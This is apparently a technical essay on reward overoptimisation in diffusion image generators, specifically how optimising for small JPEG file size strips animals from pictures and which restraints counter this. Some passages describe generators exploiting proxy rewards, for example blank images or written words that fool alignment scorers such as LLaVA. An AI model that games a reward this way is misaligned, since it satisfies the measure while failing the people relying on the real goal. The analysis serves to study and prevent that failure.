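People looking at the same pictures can disagree about whether the method has failed. Lee and colleagues consider it a success that their method preserves "only the core parts of the animals", and criticise DDPO for leaving background texture they consider redundant. Someone who wanted a photograph of a hedgehog in a garden might prefer the DDPO picture.

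The prompt settles some of these cases. If it names only an animal, a plain background satisfies it. If it is "four wolves in the park", removing the park is a failure even if all four wolves remain. But prompts omit details that people take for granted. Few people who type "hedgehog" would think to ask for spines, and the generator can save bytes by making the animal smooth.

More detail isn't always better either. After training on human preferences, Clark and colleagues' model sometimes produced elaborate pictures when prompted for a simple drawing. A check that rewards detail would score those pictures higher than a correct line drawing. Anyone who reports that a method keeps the content therefore needs to specify what had to stay in the picture, preferably before looking at the results.

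## Ways to lower the file size and keep the content

Researchers have tried several ways to restrain an optimiser before it removes the picture's content. Most limit how far the optimisation can go, and only a few measure whether the content is still there.

### Stopping early

The simplest way to keep the content is to stop training before the animals disappear from the pictures. The training program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, and someone later chooses which one to use. Black and colleagues did this by eye, taking the last checkpoint before the pictures deteriorated.

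Early stopping needs no extra training and works with any reward, but it loses part of the gain. In Lee and colleagues' DDPO run, stopping near round 100, when ImageReward peaked, would have kept a little under half of the improvement in the aesthetic score.

Two people may choose different checkpoints from the same pictures, so a fixed rule is easier to reproduce. For example, a researcher could keep the last checkpoint at which a classifier still recognises the animal in 90% of the pictures. With 200 pictures per checkpoint, a true rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a drop from 92% to 90%. With 2,000 pictures, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The chosen checkpoint may also have passed partly by luck, so the final figures should come from new prompts and new noise.

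One checkpoint has to work for every prompt, even if some animals fade earlier in training than others. A search that optimises one picture at a time can stop separately for each picture, for instance as soon as the file is below 60 kB.

### How strong the KL penalty has to be

A KL penalty limits the distance from the base model instead of the training time. Suppose the base model makes a detailed 40 kB picture 1,000 times as often as a blank 10 kB one. In the ideal distribution for the penalised objective, the ratio between them is

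$$\frac{p^\star(\text{blank})}{p^\star(\text{detailed})} = \frac{e^{30/\alpha}}{1000}.$$

The two pictures are equally likely when α = 30/ln 1000, or about 4.3 kB. Below that value, the blank picture is more likely.

| Penalty strength α | Blank pictures for each detailed one | Share of blank pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 kB | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 5 kB | 0.40 | 29% |
| 4 kB | 1.8 | 64% |
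| 3 kB | 22 | 96% |
| 2 kB | 3,269 | 99.97% |

Lowering α from 5 to 3 kB abruptly shifts the model from mostly detailed pictures to almost all blank ones. Making the blank picture rarer lowers this threshold only slowly, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two pictures' probabilities. Even if the detailed picture were a million times as likely as the blank one, the threshold would only fall to 2.2 kB.

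The threshold also depends on the prompt. With the same ratio of 1,000 and the same blank picture, it is 13 kB for a 100 kB hedgehog and 5.1 kB for a 45 kB polar bear. At α = 8 kB, the blank picture would be 77 times as likely as the hedgehog, while the polar bear would be 13 times as likely as the blank picture. Dividing the sizes by each prompt's standard deviation, as DDPO does, brings the thresholds closer together. In the earlier example with four pictures of each animal, they would be 1.8 and 1.4 standard deviations.

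These figures describe the ideal distribution, which a training run approaches only gradually. A run with a weak penalty may pass through a useful stage before its pictures go blank, and someone could stop it there. Experiments with language models by Gao and colleagues suggested that the penalty may add nothing to early stopping.

*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* later varied the strength of a KL penalty while optimising the preference score HPSv2.

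| Penalty weight | HPSv2 (optimised) | ImageReward (not optimised) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.343 | 0.642 |
| 0.002 | 0.346 | 0.741 |
| 0.01 | 0.339 | 0.787 |

With the penalty, the other score rose and the optimised score hardly changed. Early stopping normally lowers the optimised score somewhat to achieve such a gain, so the penalty seems to have done more than early stopping would.

However, another run in the same experiment casts doubt on this. The penalty has two parts, one for changes in the predicted noise and one for changes in the text embedding that the method adjusts. This run had the same weight on the embedding as the 0.0004 run but five times the weight on the predicted noise, so its penalty was stronger overall. Yet its ImageReward was only 0.303, less than half that of the 0.0004 run. Chance differences between runs may therefore be as large as the effect in the table.

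### Scaling down the trained weights

A user can also weaken the effect of fine-tuning after it has finished. This is easy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If a layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + s\,BA\,x,$$

where B and A are thin matrices and s is normally 1. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ has a million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they have only 8,000. Setting s to 0 restores the base model, and values in between give a partly adapted one.

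Clark and colleagues compared this scaling of the LoRA weights with early stopping and a KL penalty, and found that scaling worked best. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check whether the pictures had really improved.

The comparison may have been unfair to the KL penalty, because Clark and colleagues computed it only at the last denoising step. That step mainly affects fine detail, so their penalty probably did little to protect the picture's composition.

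Scaling has a practical advantage over the KL penalty because a single LoRA model can be used with any value of s, whereas each penalty strength requires its own training run. If the hedgehog has vanished from a picture, the user can lower s and generate the picture again from the same noise.

Clark and colleagues did not test scaling with a file-size reward, where it may work less well. If the same weights remove the background and smooth the fur, halving them weakens both changes. The result could be a hedgehog with slightly smooth fur against a faint background, when the user wanted normal fur and no background.

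LoRA models trained for different rewards can also be added together, each with its own scale. Clark and colleagues combined models trained for PickScore and HPSv2, and the pictures became more saturated and detailed than the base model's. Adding such a model to one trained for small files might preserve the animal, but the extra detail would make the files larger again.

### Other changes to training

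TDPO-R, a 2024 method, tries to prevent overoptimisation by repeatedly resetting the most active neurons in a network called the critic. The critic learns to predict the final reward from partly denoised pictures, so that each denoising step can be scored separately during training. Its predictions can depend too heavily on the earliest samples, and the resets counter this.

Resets address errors in the critic's predictions, but they can't remove the incentive to destroy content when the objective is file size, because even a perfect critic would predict a high reward for an empty picture. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* reports that TDPO improved its target reward only weakly, in a comparison that did not involve file size.

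Clark and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the pictures varied while training on the aesthetic score. They randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, a technique called dropout, but the pictures became nearly identical even when they switched off 95%. They also added a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch. This increased the variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and some of the pictures were overly stylised.

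Neither idea suits file size. A JPEG encoder has no neurons to switch off, and a reward for variety can favour blank pictures. Clark and colleagues tried two measures of difference, one of which was the distance between pixel values. That distance is largest between a completely black picture and a completely white one, and both compress to very small files.

### Keeping the noise plausible

Direct noise optimisation (DNO) can push the noise towards values that a random sampler would almost never draw. The network did not learn to handle such noise, so it may produce pictures that the base model would not normally make. Tang and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective that falls when the noise stops looking random.

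Probability density alone is a poor test of whether noise looks like a random Gaussian draw. The density is highest when every number is zero, but a random draw of 16,384 numbers never comes close to that. Tang and colleagues instead cut the noise into m short pieces of k numbers each, where k is usually two, and calculate the average piece and the covariance of the numbers within a piece. In real Gaussian noise, the average piece is close to zero, each number has a variance close to one, and the numbers are almost uncorrelated.

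If the average piece has length M, the chance of seeing an average at least that long in real noise is at most

$$p_1(M) = \min\big(2e^{-mM^2/(2k)},\ 1\big).$$

(The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but with "max" the bound could never fall below 1.) Suppose an optimiser adds 0.05 to each of 16,384 numbers. The change would be unnoticeable in any single number, because the numbers typically vary by about 1. But with 8,192 pieces of two numbers, M is about 0.07 and the bound is about 0.00007, so the noise is very unlikely to be a random draw.

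A similar bound, $p_2$, covers the covariance. Real noise should pass both tests in any order, so the program also shuffles the numbers, which exposes patterns that the original order might hide. The complete objective is

$$r(M_\theta(z)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_1 + \log p_2\big],$$

where the average runs over random shuffles and γ sets the strength.

Tang and colleagues tested this with prompts that contradict the reward, such as rewarding bright pictures of black animals and dark pictures of white ones. Without the extra term, a black duck turned into a white duck within 50 steps. With it, the reward rose a little more slowly, but the pictures matched their prompts much better throughout, according to the CLIP score, which compares a picture with a text. The benefit was smaller with rewards based on human preferences. When they optimised the aesthetic score, the term kept two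 other preference scores from falling.

The file-size experiments didn't include the term, so they don't show whether it keeps the animals in the pictures. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the base model occasionally makes a very plain picture from ordinary noise, and DNO has enough freedom to find such a picture.

### Penalising changes in the picture

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that limits on the noise are not enough because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. They support this with sample pictures and a simple model in which each denoising step multiplies the current value by θ and adds random noise with standard deviation σ. After T steps from two starting values, $z_1$ and $z_2$, the KL divergence between the results is

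$$\frac{\theta^2-1}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\theta^{2T}}{\theta^{2T}-1}\,(z_1-z_2)^2.$$

With many steps, the middle factor is close to 1. If σ = 1 and the starting values differ by 0.1, the divergence is about 0.001 for θ = 1.1 and about 50 for θ = 100, so no single limit on the noise can work for every network. But for any given θ, the effect can be made as small as one likes by making the change in the noise small enough. The formula doesn't show that real image generators have a large θ, and Tang and colleagues assume instead that pictures change smoothly with the noise.

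The argument is also wrong about DNO's extra term, which doesn't limit the distance from the starting noise. Two independent random draws are far apart, yet both pass the term's tests. A more relevant objection is that the term is computed only from the noise, not from the picture.

MIRA adds a penalty intended to keep the pictures themselves close to those from the original noise. The sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so one starting noise $z_0$ can lead to many pictures. The penalty should be the KL divergence between the pictures that the optimised noise z can lead to and those that $z_0$ can lead to. Nobody can compute this divergence directly for a real generator, so Zhai and colleagues replace it with

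$$\sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big(\lVert s(x_t \mid z_0)\rVert^2 - \lVert s(x_t \mid z)\rVert^2\Big),$$

where s, the score, is the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable.

The derivation starts from a valid upper bound, the KL divergence between whole denoising paths. Computing this bound requires evaluating both terms on the same path, which starts from $z$. The published algorithm uses two paths instead. It runs the sampler once from $z_0$ and stores the total, $S_0$. It then runs the sampler from $z$, calculates the total $S$ along that path, and uses $S_0 - S$ as the penalty.

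Unlike a KL divergence, this difference can be negative. If $S_0$ is 100 and S is 103, the penalty is −3, which rewards the optimiser for moving away from the original noise. Zhai and colleagues attribute small negative values in their measurements to random sampling error, but an optimiser could keep lowering the penalty below zero by increasing S.

Another problem is that the derivation's definitions make $\sigma_t^2\lVert s\rVert^2$ the squared length of the random noise that the sampler added at step t, so the algorithm would compare the lengths of two sets of noise, not the pictures. Calculating the score from the network's own noise estimate would measure something else, but the resulting difference would not be a KL divergence either.

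The evidence for MIRA therefore has to come from its experiments. The table shows the results with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 animal prompts. The last column gives the CLIP score of the pictures optimised for the aesthetic score.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Darkness | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.37 | 0.09 | – |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 0.35 | 24.1 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 1.04 | 23.0 |
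| MIRA | 5.65 | 0.89 | 26.0 |

MIRA matched the prompts best but achieved only 8% of DNO's improvement in the aesthetic score. Picking the best of 50 random pictures raised the score more and took a third of the time. MIRA's good match with the prompts may therefore come largely from changing the pictures so little. Even so, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80% of comparisons, which suggests that DNO changed the pictures too much.

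The darkness results are more convincing. MIRA achieved 84% of DNO's improvement, and GPT-4o, as judge, preferred MIRA's pictures in 64% of comparisons. A stronger penalty lowered the darkness reward but improved the match with the prompt. Zhai and colleagues note that stopping early would also give up some of the reward for a better match.

### Ranking pairs of pictures by file size

File size has no gradient, so Zhai and colleagues developed a variant called MIRA-DPO, which uses the reward only to rank pairs. It starts with two noise arrays and generates a picture from each. The picture with the smaller file is the winner, whether it is smaller by one byte or by 40 kB. The program then adjusts both arrays to reduce

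$$L = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,(D_w - D_l)\big).$$

Here $D_w$ is MIRA's estimate of how far the winner has moved from its own starting point, and $D_l$ is the same estimate for the loser. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Reducing this loss increases $D_w$ and decreases $D_l$, so it moves the winner further from its starting point and pulls the loser back. MIRA penalises movement away from the original noise, but MIRA-DPO encourages it for the winner. The only limit on this effect is that the loss flattens as the gap between $D_w$ and $D_l$ grows.

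The winner also moves in a direction set by the gradient of $D_w$, which contains no information about file size. Each comparison supplies one bit of information (which of the two files is smaller), so 50 steps supply 50 bits. When DPO fine-tunes a model, many pairs train the same weights, so the model can learn what the winners have in common. But MIRA-DPO has only two noise arrays to learn from.

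The published JPEG test compares MIRA-DPO with DNO on two prompts, a blue pig and a yellow rabbit. Over 50 steps, DNO's pictures became nearly blank, while MIRA-DPO's still showed the animals. Zhai and colleagues describe the compression as significant but give no file sizes. MIRA-DPO may have kept the animals only because it reduced the file sizes less, in which case stopping DNO earlier could have worked just as well. Comparing the two methods' pictures at the same file size would settle this.

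Zhai and colleagues state that they ran DNO with its own restraint, the noise term, unless they noted otherwise, and they note no exception for the JPEG test. If the term was on, it didn't prevent the blank pictures.

### Changing only the empty prompt

A different kind of restraint is to let the optimiser change only something that has less power to destroy the picture. Null-text optimisation adjusts the embedding, or numerical code, of the empty prompt φ. Classifier-free guidance combines the noise estimate for φ with the one for the user's prompt c:

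$$\tilde\epsilon = s\,\epsilon(c) - (s-1)\,\epsilon(\phi).$$

With a guidance strength s of 7.5, the guided estimate is 7.5 times the estimate for the prompt minus 6.5 times the estimate for the empty prompt. Because the second term is subtracted, changing φ works like a negative prompt and moves the picture away from whatever φ represents. The estimate for "hedgehog" still contributes at every step, which should help to keep the hedgehog in the picture.

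*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* argues that text embeddings have a meaningful structure, so changing them alters what the picture shows and can't simply add a noise pattern that exploits the reward. This is a good reason to expect the method to make scorers harder to fool. It is less relevant to file size, because meaningful changes, such as removing a background or even an animal, can also shrink the file.

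The choice of variable isn't the only thing that helps keep the content, because the method has other restraints. One is the two-part KL penalty described above, which fades during generation. With 100 denoising steps, it reaches zero after 87 and stays there. The method also runs a small search that works against these restraints, similar to SVDD-PM with three candidates at each step.

For file size, the program uses zeroth-order estimation with four random changes to the embedding. The table shows the results with Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over three random seeds. The optimiser used only the file size. Higher is better for the other four measures.

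| Measure | Base model | DNO | Null-text optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 81.5 kB | 30.1 kB | 33.7 kB |
| PickScore | 0.218 | 0.190 | 0.204 |
| HPSv2 | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.253 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.24 | 3.99 | 4.65 |
| ImageReward | 0.34 | −1.54 | −0.89 |

Null-text optimisation achieved 93% of DNO's reduction in file size and did about half to two-thirds as much damage to the other scores. That is a better trade-off than DNO's, unless most of the drop in DNO's scores came while it was saving the last 3.6 kB. We can't rule this out because the table has only one result for each method.

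Both methods made every other score worse than the base model's. ImageReward partly measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and its fall from 0.34 to −0.89 suggests that many pictures no longer matched their prompts well. With PickScore as the reward, the same method raised ImageReward from 0.34 to 0.95. Preference scores tend to rise together because they are all higher for attractive pictures that match the prompt. File size does not measure how well a picture matches its prompt, so a restraint that works well with a preference score may be too weak for file size.

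With 100 denoising steps, the method's published settings imply more than 7,000 reward queries per picture. That is over four times as many as any method in the earlier cost table needs to optimise one picture.

### Adding content to the reward

None of these restraints tells the optimiser that a hedgehog matters more than a background. The reward itself can do so if it includes a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt:

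$$r(x, c) = -\,\text{size}(x) + \lambda\,A(x, c).$$

Here A is an alignment score, for example from a classifier or a vision-language model. If A is 1 when the picture shows a dog and 0 when it doesn't, a picture with a dog can be λ kilobytes larger than one without and do equally well on the objective.

Another option is to set a minimum for the alignment score A and reject every picture below it. A simpler change, which needs no alignment score, is to stop rewarding reductions below a target size. With a target of 60 kB, a 20 kB file gets the same reward as a 60 kB file.

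The table applies these ideas to the invented example of the three dog pictures, assuming α = 10 kB and an alignment score that is always right.

| Reward | Dog in a detailed garden | Dog on a plain background | Almost blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size only | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| File size, with no gain below 60 kB | 14.1% | 77.3% | 8.6% |
| File size plus 50 kB for showing a dog | 15.0% | 81.7% | 3.3% |
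| File size, rejecting pictures without a dog | 15.5% | 84.5% | 0% |

All three changes help far more than adjusting α, since the share of dogs on plain backgrounds never rose above 32.2% with file size alone. The target size works because it removes the advantage of a blank picture, and the base model makes dogs on plain backgrounds nine times as often as blank pictures. The target would work less well if it were too low for a recognisable dog, and a target that suits a polar bear may be too low for a hedgehog.

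A minimum alignment score can apply to each picture or only to the average. Best-of-N can easily apply it to each picture by discarding those that fail and keeping the smallest file among the rest. Fine-tuning more often controls the average, by raising λ when average alignment is too low and lowering λ when it is higher than necessary. But a generator can reach an average of 0.8 by making 80% of its pictures perfect and leaving the other 20% blank.

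Adding the file size and alignment terms before DDPO normalises the sum, with λ in kilobytes, keeps the intended trade-off between them. If DDPO normalised each term separately, saving 100 bytes could eventually count as much as losing a dog from the image.

Clark and colleagues combined three rewards in their largest training run, with weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic score. They chose the weights by trying a few settings and looking at the pictures. PickScore and HPSv2 both compare the picture with the prompt, and the trained model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the base model followed less than half the time. This suggests that including alignment in the reward can work, but none of these three rewards favours empty pictures, as a reward for small files does.

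The drawback is that an alignment scorer can be fooled. When Clark and colleagues also trained a model on CLIP similarity alone, using the same raccoon prompt, the similarity rose but the pictures got worse after many training steps. The misspelt words that fooled LLaVA in Black and colleagues' experiment are another example.

A file-size reward makes this kind of trick more likely, because a few letters on a plain background make a small file. Suppose one picture in 10,000 from the base model is a 25 kB image of the word "dog", and the scorer accepts it as a dog. With the 50 kB bonus, such pictures make up 2.9% of the results at α = 10 kB and 54% at α = 5 kB. Rejecting pictures without a dog gives almost the same percentages, because the scorer accepts the written word there too.

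An alignment score also preserves only the content it measures. If LLaVA still recognises a hedgehog without spines, the generator can remove the spines without lowering the score.

A second scorer of a different kind, such as an object detector trained on photographs, might give a low score to a picture of the written word. But once it is part of the reward, it can no longer be used as an independent check on the pictures.
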